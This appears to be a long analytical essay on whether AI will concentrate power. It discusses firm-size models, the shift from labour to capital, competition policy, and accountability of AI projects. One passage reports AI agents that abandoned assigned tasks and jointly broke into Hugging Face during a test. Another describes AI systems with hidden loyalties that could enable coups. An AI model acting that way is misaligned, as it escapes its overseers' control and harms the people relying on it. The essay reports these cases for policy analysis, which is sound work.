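The four companies' combined profit would be $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. Nearly all the gains from automation would go to others, and Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might fall as a result. They offer this as one plausible future among many, and it depends heavily on the companies' profit margin. At a 30% margin, their combined profit would be $12 trillion, or 1.8% of world output.

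History gives some support to the low figure. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI, finds that the companies that built railways, power grids, telephone networks and airlines rarely kept the value they created. In the late 1990s, telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. The essay argues that AI companies' profits will depend on whether they can become more like sellers of business software, whose customers find it hard to leave. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* says its author had wondered whether AI might become a low-margin business like solar power, but the rise of coding agents made that less certain. Companies that quickly copy the leaders may still drive margins down.

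These companies would be powerful even with thin profits. Each would have revenue equal to 1.5% of world output, while no company today has revenue of even 1%. Goldstein and Salib themselves call the four "immensely powerful". A company that spends $9.9 trillion a year decides where to build, which suppliers survive and what its AI systems will refuse to do, even if its shareholders receive very little. Customers could limit this power by switching among the four, but only on matters where the four behaved differently.

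The scenario also leaves open who receives the rest of the money. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a dominant chip manufacturer, might take the surplus. Existing monopolies in other industries could also keep what they save by automating.

### Why firms stop growing

The scenario is about companies that sell AI, while *Organizing Intelligence*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), considers the firms that use it. The paper starts from a question that the economist Ronald Coase made famous: why doesn't one giant firm employ everyone? A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over, and drift towards their own goals.

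Their model separates competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their worked example, a firm with m workers, who may be people or copies of an AI, has

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1),

where L is the workers' competence and y is their average coordination ability. The middle term represents the gains from dividing the work, which rise quickly and then level off. The last term represents the difficulty of coordinating, and it shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1. Output per worker is highest where the two effects balance, at

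1.75/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m),

which gives a best size of

m* = 1.75/(1−y) − 1.

| Coordination ability (y) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 workers |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 | About 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Small improvements matter much more near 1. Going from 0.97 to 0.99 adds more than 100 workers to the best firm size, while going from 0.75 to 0.90 adds about ten. The formula does not include competence, so if every worker became twice as good at the job, firms would produce twice as much but their best size would stay the same.

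The model also helps explain why an AI that beats most individuals may not beat a firm. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Imas and colleagues measure competence by the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the weaker skill, so each scores only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is also 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would outperform either specialist alone but not the team.

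### What happens as AI improves

Imas and colleagues then add AI to an invented economy of 14 people. Six are coders, six are writers, and two are coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but good at helping others work together. Firms can run any number of copies of the AI at a computing cost of 1 unit each. They sell in a large market, where buyers take any quantity at the same price, and a small one, where nobody wants more than 200 units.

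| Kind of AI | Abilities | Firms | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Matches the average person at tasks and coordination | AI firms have about seven copies | Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
| Supercompetent | Beats everyone at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies | Coordinators earn more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39 |
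| Supercooperative | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best people at every task | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, while human and mixed firms share the small one | Specialists keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligent | Beats everyone at both tasks and at coordination, which is above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, while human and AI firms share the small one | Specialists keep their jobs, but coordinators lose theirs |

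The last row describes an AI that has only just become superintelligent. Imas and colleagues do not consider whether people would keep their jobs if it improved further.

One firm takes over the large market because costs rise more slowly than output once y is above 1. For a very large AI firm, the cost of producing a quantity Q is proportional to Q^(1/y). If y is 1.2, producing 1,000 times as much costs only about 316 times as much, so the biggest firm can undercut all the others. In the small market, firms run out of customers before any of them gets that big. With a coordination ability of 1.05 and a score of 4 at both tasks, nine or ten copies could produce all 200 units. A firm that small gains little from being able to grow without limit, which leaves room for firms that employ people.

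A single firm's cost advantage could still be small. Splitting a large market between two equal firms multiplies the total cost by 2^(1−1/y), which adds 12% if y is 1.2 and 3% if it is 1.05. In the model, even a 3% advantage is enough for one firm to take the whole market, because all firms sell the same thing and customers care only about price. Real customers might pay 3% more for a different product, just as they might keep a second AI developer in business. Imas and colleagues also expect regulation, limited capacity, fixed contracts and competition among AI suppliers to prevent a single giant firm in practice.

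The model also doesn't show that the same firm would dominate every industry, because it includes only one large market. One giant firm might dominate banking and another software. A "giant" firm could also supply an entire industry with a small workforce, even counting its AI copies, because once coordination is well above 1, improving it further lets the firm serve all its customers with fewer copies.

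### Can AI agents work together yet?

AI coordination seems to be well short of the threshold for the giant firm, where doubling the number of agents more than doubles output. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power of between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raises output by 39–60%. They caution that the estimate ignores one of the main reasons for using many agents, which is to finish sooner.

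Other studies they cite, from 2025, found that teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and that adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Agents have improved greatly since then, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still credited teamwork among agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

Imas and colleagues also count the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a failure of coordination. The agents neglected their assigned work and posted 70,000 messages on their own message board, based partly on false beliefs about how the test would be graded. But some 700 of them worked together on the break-in. Although the episode is good evidence that large groups of agents are unreliable, it is rather poor evidence that they can't cooperate.

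Better organisation might also improve coordination without a better model. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) argues that principles from human organisations can help teams of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world, work together at larger scales. A threshold that depends on how the agents are organised as well as on the underlying model would be hard to predict, and tests of single agents would not detect it.

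So far the main change is that some firms have become smaller. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups of the same age and have flatter hierarchies. The model predicts this pattern for AI that is very competent but poorly coordinated.

### One producer without monopoly profits

Every firm in this model breaks even, including the giant one. If it charged more than its costs, a newcomer could offer to replace it on terms that left customers and workers at least as well off. This threat keeps the price down even though only one firm is producing. Production can therefore be concentrated without monopoly profit, and a regulator who looked only at profits would miss the concentration.

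The threat of new competitors is real in the model because it assumes that anyone can rent unlimited AI at a fixed price. That rules out a chip shortage or a developer that refuses to supply its customers' competitors. If newcomers could not get the same AI, the giant firm could raise its prices. It would also have power that profits don't measure, because a hospital or a government that depended on it would have no other supplier.

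People can lose their jobs even if no firm becomes giant. In another version of the example, Imas and colleagues raise the lowest wage people will accept to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They give the AI a score of 4 at both tasks and gradually improve its coordination. When coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. The best AI firm then has only about 11 copies, and the industry is still full of small competitors, none of which employs a coder or writer.

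### From workers to owners

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover or a single winner. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

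Workers have received about 60% of American output for more than a century. If AI does their work, that share goes by default to whoever owns the AI, the machines, the land and the energy supply. Competition among developers may determine which owners gain most, but it does not return that share to workers.

Combining this with Goldstein and Salib's growth figures gives a sense of scale. Suppose workers worldwide now receive 60% of output and their share falls to 10% by 2045.

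| | Today | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $672 trillion |
| Workers' share | 60% | 10% |
| Workers' income | $66 trillion | $67 trillion |
| Owners' income | $44 trillion | $605 trillion |

Workers as a group are no poorer, but owners receive almost 14 times as much as before. The four AI companies' profits of $400 billion are less than 0.1% of the owners' total, so income can shift enormously from labour to capital even when AI companies earn low profits. Labour's 10% share in this example is invented. Kulveit and colleagues expect the share to fall towards zero if AI becomes better than people at nearly all work. They call it relative disempowerment if people remain comfortable but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

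Workers' bargaining power may not fall as smoothly as their pay. If machines did 90% of the work in a port but could not run without a dozen technicians, those technicians could stop the port by going on strike. Workers as a group would lose their bargaining power only when few essential jobs remained. Partial automation could even make some workers more powerful, as it does for the coordinators in Imas and colleagues' example, who come to earn more than the specialists.

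### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future government whose revenue comes from AI companies with one whose revenue comes from oil. Most governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil has less reason to build them, and often less reason to listen to its citizens. Drago and Laine expect a government funded by AI companies to face the same temptation to neglect its citizens. They think the temptation would be stronger than with oil, because AI would replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, and because AI does not run out.

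Their own examples show that oil doesn't determine the outcome. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to receive slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend what they think they must to stay in power. If AI can watch for unrest and put it down, rulers would have less to fear and so less reason to spend on their people. Oman also shows that people can share in a country's wealth without gaining much power, since its sultan gave them hospitals but little say in government.

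Norway did much better. It has an oil fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and it is still a democracy. But Norway had decades of stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Today's democracies therefore have more reason for hope than the phrase "intelligence curse" implies, although Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

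### Could ordinary people keep their share?

Competition pushes companies to pass savings on to customers, so lower wages may buy more. Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on housing and 70% on things that AI can make. If the price of those things falls by 90%, the household can buy everything it bought before for 37% of its old income. It would be better off even if its pay were cut in half, but worse off if its pay fell by more than 63%, or if its pay were cut in half and its rent doubled. Falling prices are a good answer to the fear of poverty as long as people have some income and AI does not drive up the cost of land and energy, but they do little to restore bargaining power.

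New small firms could spread the gains further. Goldstein and Salib note that AI may cut the money and staff needed to start a business, which would favour smaller companies. Drago and Laine agree that AI has already made starting one easier, but they worry that an investor could later use AI systems to run hundreds of start-ups and no longer need a human founder. A founder's income would also depend on having something competitors lack, such as a licence, a good location or customers' trust. If anyone can start the same business with the same rented AI, competition will push down its profits, as it does those of the AI companies.

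Governments could also tax the owners. In the 2045 example, a 20% tax on owners' income would raise $121 trillion a year, or about $12,700 for each of 9.5 billion people, which is close to today's world output per person. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would do this, because a country that taxed AI heavily could fall behind its rivals, and because few governments would send the money abroad. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

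Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making everyone rely on the state staying democratic, while AI weakened the state's reasons to stay democratic. But votes can protect people who no longer work. In many democracies, pensioners live largely on government payments, and politicians court them because they vote. It is harder to say whether votes would still protect people if hardly anyone worked, since today's pensioners live under governments that need the obedience of everyone else.

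Broad ownership answers this worry better than taxation. If citizens owned shares in the companies, chips and robots, their income would not depend on the next government budget. The managers of a national fund like Norway's control the shares on everyone's behalf, so citizens get the money but only indirect control. People who hold shares themselves would have more independence, but those who are short of money may sell, and ownership could become concentrated again within a generation. The time to spread ownership would be before most jobs disappear, while workers can still demand it.

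People might also react early enough to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Millions of unemployed voters could elect governments that restrict automation, and companies could lose the customers whose spending pays for better AI. This is a strong objection to treating the loss of influence as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and countries that hold back would lose ground to those that don't.

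### A different argument

The shift from labour to capital could happen without any developer gaining a lead or defeating its rivals, for example with ten equal developers or with free open-weight models. It does not produce a single ruler either, since millions of shareholders and dozens of governments could hold most of the power and disagree about almost everything. If the shift happens, it therefore does not show that the concentration argument is right. Pluralists would still have to deal with this possibility even if they completely refuted that argument.

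The shift to capital strengthens steps 3 and 4 of the concentration argument in one way, if there is a leader to take advantage of it. As automation replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help seize power, a leader could take control with a smaller advantage.

It gives much less support to step 5, where the remedy is coordination over who builds AI. A single international project that automated all work would put people out of their jobs as surely as ten competing companies would, and leave them dependent on that project for their income. Drago and Laine instead propose defences against AI catastrophes that don't require central control, AI that works for individual users, and stronger democratic institutions. They share the pluralist's goal but don't expect competition among developers to achieve it.

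If countries automate their armies, offices and factories mainly because they fear falling behind, an agreement among them could still relieve that pressure. It would have to cover how governments and employers use AI, which an agreement about training frontier models might not do.

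## Are coordination and concentration the only two options?

Suppose all four premises of the concentration argument are true, and an unchecked AI race does end with power in very few hands. Avoiding that outcome would then require checking the race somehow, but putting one body in charge of AI development is only one way to do that.

### From a tendency to a policy

*All Watched Over* calls concentration of power a possible "default path" for AI, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek accepted something close to step 1, that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. But their first recommendation was that competition authorities stop leading firms from shutting out challengers.

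A little algebra shows how a tendency can be real and still lose. Let g be the logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Suppose economies of scale widen this gap at a rate s, and the spread of know-how narrows it at a rate κ. Then

dg/dt = (s − κ)g.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader is twice as capable as its rival and has a scale effect of 20% a year. After ten years, it would be 6.6 times as capable if know-how spreads at 10% a year, but only 1.3 times as capable if it spreads at 30%. Economies of scale are equally strong in both cases, so a government that can speed up the spread of know-how doesn't need to abolish them to narrow the gap. But if automated research made the scale effect jump within months, few governments could raise the rate of spread as quickly.

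According to Step 4, rivals can't use law or force to restore the balance. If law could never restrain a leading developer, a coordinating body couldn't restrain one either. A supporter of the argument must therefore mean that law fails once the leader is far ahead, so coordination has to start before then. But competition law and compulsory sharing could also start before then, so the need to act early is no reason to prefer central control.

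A rule can also bind every AI developer without creating a central developer. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the blogger pgasawa calls the choice between those two dangers a false dichotomy and looks for safety measures that don't depend on the companies' goodwill. AI companies now decide which outside evaluators may test their models, when they may test them, and how much the evaluators may publish. A law could take those decisions away from the companies and still leave them free to compete.

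### Compulsory diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, accepts much of the concentration argument in his essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025). Where economies of scale exist, he reasons, an actor with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, so its lead grows. The difficulty of running large organisations used to limit that lead, as did the spread of knowledge when people changed jobs, traded and took products apart. Buterin thinks both limits have weakened, because automation makes large organisations easier to manage and a company can now let millions of people use a product without letting them inspect or change it.

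He therefore wants governments and others to force technological diffusion. His precedents include the European Union's rule that phones must use a standard charging port, bans on agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and software licences that require anyone who distributes a modified program to share the modified code. He also suggests a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is and falls to zero if its maker shares the technology. Another method is to build products that plug into a dominant company's service without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

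The precedents required less of companies than frontier AI would. A standard charging port reveals nothing about how to build a phone, and an AI developer could adopt a standard interface and still keep its training methods secret. The tax is more relevant because it puts a price on secrecy. Suppose a developer sells $30 billion worth of AI in a country and expects to lose $5 billion of that if it shares its methods. A 10% tax on sales would cost it $3 billion, so it would keep the secret and pay. A 20% tax would cost it $6 billion, so it would do better to share.

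Supporters of the concentration argument worry most about a developer that keeps its best system in-house to speed up its own research. A tax on sales would not apply to that system, because nobody sells it. Compulsory diffusion would have to cover it too, so officials would need to know that it exists and have the power to demand the secrets behind it.

### Regulate now or wait?

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before AI companies become entrenched. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology to regulate it confidently, and by the time they know enough, its owners are powerful enough to resist. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the technology changes quickly but the industry's structure doesn't. Events since 2024 support this claim better for chips and cloud computing than for models, where DeepSeek and reinforcement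 learning changed how companies compete.

They doubt that ordinary antitrust lawsuits would be enough. American courts require plaintiffs who allege below-cost pricing to show that the defendant could later recoup its losses. In 2009 the Supreme Court also rejected a complaint by internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. An AI developer that rents computers from a competitor could be in a similar position.

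Narechania and Sitaraman therefore favour rules that apply in advance, most of which come from the regulation of railways, telephones and other utilities:

- **Structural separation** keeps a company out of certain lines of business. A 1906 law stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from owning AI models.
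- **Equal access** lets a company stay in both businesses but makes it serve competitors on the same terms as itself.
- **Interoperability** makes switching easier, as when telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers. A common interface could let a business replace one AI model with another.
- **A public option** is a government service that competes with private ones, such as a public cloud for researchers.

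Strict separation could backfire. Google would have to split its Gemini models from its cloud business, even though having its own chips and data centres has helped it compete with both Nvidia and the other developers. If the rule covered partial stakes, as the railway law did, Google and Amazon could no longer both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Equal access would do less damage, but regulators would have to examine prices and complaints case by case.

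Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now" about market power, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep them trying but can still profit from success. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may already be close to that point. They particularly oppose regulation in which a government accepts one dominant supplier and controls its price and quality. They want many companies to make expensive bets, most of which will fail, because even leading experts disagree about how to improve AI.

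That objection is strong against a regulated monopoly but weak against equal access or interoperability, which leave the bets to the companies. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that most of the other proposals are meant to increase competition. They expect little from a public developer, because it would have to compete for engineers to whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. But they would support one with a specific goal that private companies were unlikely to pursue.

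The choice between acting and waiting depends on how easily a government could undo a monopoly later. Let p be the chance that the market tips to one firm, H the harm if it stays that way, and q the chance that the government can still reverse it. Leaving out the cost of acting later, early regulation is worthwhile if its cost c satisfies

c < p(1 − q)H.

If p is 20% and H is 100, early regulation is worth a cost of up to 2 when q is 90% and up to 10 when q is 50%. Goldstein and Salib assume that q is high because they expect followers to erode a monopoly even without government help. Anyone who accepts step 3 must think q is low, since a leader that can turn its lead into political power can also block regulation. Supporters of the concentration argument therefore have more reason than most people to want competition rules now.

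### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). One of his examples is a policy that let Anthropic quietly worsen the answers its product gave to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks it should never have been the company's decision.

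Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share powerful computers, advanced models and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which he co-founded. That is less than the estimated $140 million cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Konwinski accepts that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources will lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook.

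If the commons succeeded, it could help the leader too, since the leader can use whatever the commons publishes and may have far more chips to exploit it with. The commons would narrow the gap only if its discoveries helped followers more than the leader, for instance by making training cheaper. It would be more useful as a check on the companies, since independent researchers could test the companies' claims and explain the risks to governments.

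Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. Narechania and Sitaraman also credit rules that kept the companies carrying internet traffic from favouring their own services. But this open design did not stop a few companies from dominating what was built on it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* points out that the companies that shaped the era of online platforms are now at the centre of AI. The precedent supports a commons combined with regulation better than a commons alone.

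### Preparing for AI that many people have

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. They favour a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one.

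Some of this work is ordinary. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, along with help for organisations that can't afford good computer security. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

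Resilience weakens one of the main reasons for central control. If a city can contain an engineered disease with clean air and vaccines, its government has less need to keep every capable model away from the public. Better computer security would also make it harder for a leader to disable its rivals. But clean air and vaccines would not stop a company from buying its competitors or gaining influence over a government.

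Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations change slowly enough to hold back AI's effects. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. If they are right, there is time to build defences, and step 3 is probably false. Anyone who assumes step 3 anyway has to expect much less from resilience, because the leader might act before the defences were ready.

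### What diffusion costs

Diffusion spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Konwinski takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but argues that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation. This approach works when people can survive the first mistake and withdraw the faulty product, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

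Suppose 1,000 groups have a model that could help them cause a disaster, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If 100,000 groups have the model, a disaster is almost certain. Defences that stop 99 of every 100 otherwise successful attacks bring the chance back to 9.5%. A hundredfold increase in access therefore requires a hundredfold improvement in defence to keep the risk the same. Buterin recognises this problem and wants people to speed up defensive technology as they spread other technology. He compares the choice to geography, where open steppes reward conquerors while mountains and rivers protect people who want to govern themselves.

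Governments can also choose what to spread. An equal-access rule could require a developer to serve competing businesses but still let it screen customers for signs of terrorism. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that licensing users of cloud computing or models could help keep AI from bad actors, though they admit that this may raise barriers to entry.

Another compromise is to require developers to share their methods after a delay, so that defenders can prepare. At METR's current doubling time, a 12-month delay would leave the leader about ten times as capable as a follower that relies on the shared methods. A shorter delay would narrow the gap but give defenders less time. Faster AI progress makes it harder to find a delay that protects people from both misuse and domination.

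### Is every remedy a form of coordination?

A defender of the concentration argument can reply that all these pluralist proposals are forms of coordination, because they need a collective authority. Somebody must order companies to share, punish a cloud company that favours its own models, and pay for the commons and the vaccines. Some of the rules would also have to apply across borders. If the United States made its developers publish their methods and China didn't, American companies would give away their lead and get nothing back.

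The pluralist can answer that "coordination" has now changed its meaning. Courts that enforce contracts are a collective authority too, but a market with courts is not a planned economy. If every enforceable law counts as coordination, step 5 means only that power will concentrate unless there are some laws. Many pluralists already agree with that, and it is no argument for a single body that decides who may build advanced AI.

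The proposals differ a great deal in what the authority does.

| Proposal | What the authority does | Who chooses which frontier models to build |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Pays for defences | Developers |
| Research commons | Helps pay for shared computers | Developers and independent researchers |
| Equal access | Punishes companies that favour themselves | Developers |
| Compulsory diffusion | Taxes secrecy or orders companies to share | Developers |
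| Agreed limits on training | Inspects developers and stops forbidden projects | Developers, within the limits |
| Single international project | Builds frontier AI and bars others from doing so | The project |

The authority owns the most powerful AI only in the last row. If that authority became corrupt, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist it with. A corrupt competition regulator could also do serious damage, but it would not have a superintelligence of its own.

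Coordination and concentration are harder to separate in practice. An agency that can force a company to hand over its most valuable secrets needs inspectors, technical experts and access to data centres. Enforcing a training limit takes much the same staff and powers, which a later government could use to enforce a monopoly.

Developers could also coordinate among themselves while remaining separate. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI, with more outside observers. However, competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but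 that companies may avoid them for fear of antitrust action. He wants American policy to allow safety work while keeping the core principles of competition law.

The remaining case for central control is mostly about speed. If a developer could go from a small lead to domination within a few months, a tax or a lawsuit would come too late, and only an authority already inside the data centres could stop it. If the process took ten years, competition rules would have time to work. Supporters of a single project therefore have to defend a forecast of very rapid progress as well as the claim that competition concentrates power.

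### An endless race or a won race?

The concentration argument and Scott Alexander's fear of endless competition can't both be right about the same competitors at the same time, so evidence for one often counts against the other. The lead changed often in late 2026, which makes continued competition look more likely and an early victory less likely.

Competition can precede concentration. Developers may race for years until automated research lets one of them pull away. The two can also coexist, for example if one company dominates each country while the countries keep racing each other.

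If the stages are successive, keeping rivals level makes the first one last longer. Suppose that each year of racing carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance that somebody wins. The chance that catastrophe comes first is

2 / (2 + 10) ≈ 17%.

If compulsory diffusion cuts the yearly chance of a winner to 1% and changes nothing else, the chance that catastrophe comes first rises from 17% to 67%, although the race also lasts much longer on average. Bringing that chance back to 17% would require cutting the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.2%. A pluralist who wants to keep the race close therefore also has to make it safer.

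Compulsory diffusion may itself slow the race somewhat, because a developer that must share its discoveries has less to gain from rushing to make them first. Goldstein and Salib count weaker incentives to innovate as a cost of regulating market power. But they also say they are very sympathetic to the concern that highly advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that slower progress would give people time to reduce the danger. They treat this concern as separate from market power. For anyone who worries about both, a rule that makes winning less profitable could spread power and slow the race at once.

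## Would coordination be more accountable than the winner of a race?

Supporters of the concentration argument end with a choice between coordination that answers to the public and a race winner that answers to nobody. Neither half is true by definition. An international agency can ignore the public, and a company with the best AI in the world still has to obey the courts as long as the police can enter its offices. Whoever holds power over advanced AI is accountable only if at least four things are true:

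- Outsiders know the rules that the power-holder must follow.
- Someone independent can inspect what it is doing.
- Someone can stop or replace it, even if it resists.
- It can't rewrite the rules on its own.

These conditions depend on one another. Inspectors achieve little if nobody can act on their findings, and a board's right to dismiss a chief executive is worthless if the chief executive can abolish the board.

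### Five arrangements on paper

The table shows how two kinds of race winner and three kinds of coordination do on the four tests, assuming the governments involved are democracies.

| Who holds the power | Rules outsiders know | Who can inspect | Who can stop it | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning company | Company law and its own policies | Regulators and courts | Its government, while that is still stronger | The legislature for laws, the company for its policies |
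| Winning state | Its constitution | Its legislature, courts and press | Its own voters, but no foreigners | Its own institutions |
| Single national project | A founding law, probably with secret parts | Officials and lawmakers with security clearance | The government that runs it | The same government |
| International project | A treaty | Member governments | Members acting together, if no host can seize the computers | Members, by an agreed vote |
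| Rules over several developers | Published law | A regulator and auditors | The regulator can stop a developer, and courts can stop the regulator | The legislature |

The last two arrangements do best in theory, because no single participant can both break the rules and change them. Some race winners would be partly accountable, though. A winning American company would start out under American law, and a winning American government would still face elections. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so nearly everyone that government could dominate would have no vote. A winning dictatorship would probably fail all four tests.

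Much of coordination's apparent advantage arises because supporters of step 5 compare the race winner after its victory, when governments can no longer enforce the law against it, with a coordinating body that hasn't built anything yet and is still bound by its charter. A single project that owned the world's only superintelligence would be as hard to hold to the law as a company that owned one. Rules over several developers avoid this problem because the regulator never owns a superintelligence, but they work only while no developer is strong enough to defy the regulator.

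### When rulers no longer need people

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. South Korea's constitution protected its democracy partly because the people Yoon needed were reluctant to help him violate it.

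AI could remove that protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask whether a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out decisions. A leader whose AI systems could do both jobs would need far fewer people to cooperate.

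Suppose a plot fails if any participant exposes it, and each participant has an independent 1% chance of doing so. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten, the chance is about 90%. Real plotters don't tell everyone in advance, and soldiers often wait to see who is winning, so these figures exaggerate how safe we are now. But that safety still shrinks quickly as a plot needs fewer people.

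Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. AI workers could be loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the law. They could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so an army might buy AI systems that obey it for years and then obey their developer instead. A few people could also keep the most dangerous AI abilities to themselves.

The most likely plotters, on this account, are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Some of these people would be in charge whether a company won a race or governments merged all AI projects into one. The winning company's chief executive might be able to instruct its AI without asking anyone, and so might the director of a national project. The head of state might also be able to instruct the national project's AI, and have a loyal army from the start.

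Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's systems turned against the government, the other suppliers' systems might still defend it. A country with a single AI project has no second supplier, so centralisation removes one of the main safeguards. But competition between companies doesn't stop a chief executive from taking sole control of the company's best model. Preventing that requires rules inside the company and people who can check that it follows them.

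### Should the West have only one AGI project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how merging Western AGI development into one project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit might be modest. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also has useful effects, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

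Pooling US chips in a single project could increase or reduce the country's lead over China. It might give the United States a large enough lead to pause before building superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large merged project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

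Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI, because no competitor could take its customers. A single project would probably be closer to the White House than any one of several projects, since the United States has only one president.

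A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. Its founders could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than competition, because a company that refuses to sell good AI loses business to its rivals, while a project with no rivals can drop its policy of selling it. They also had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

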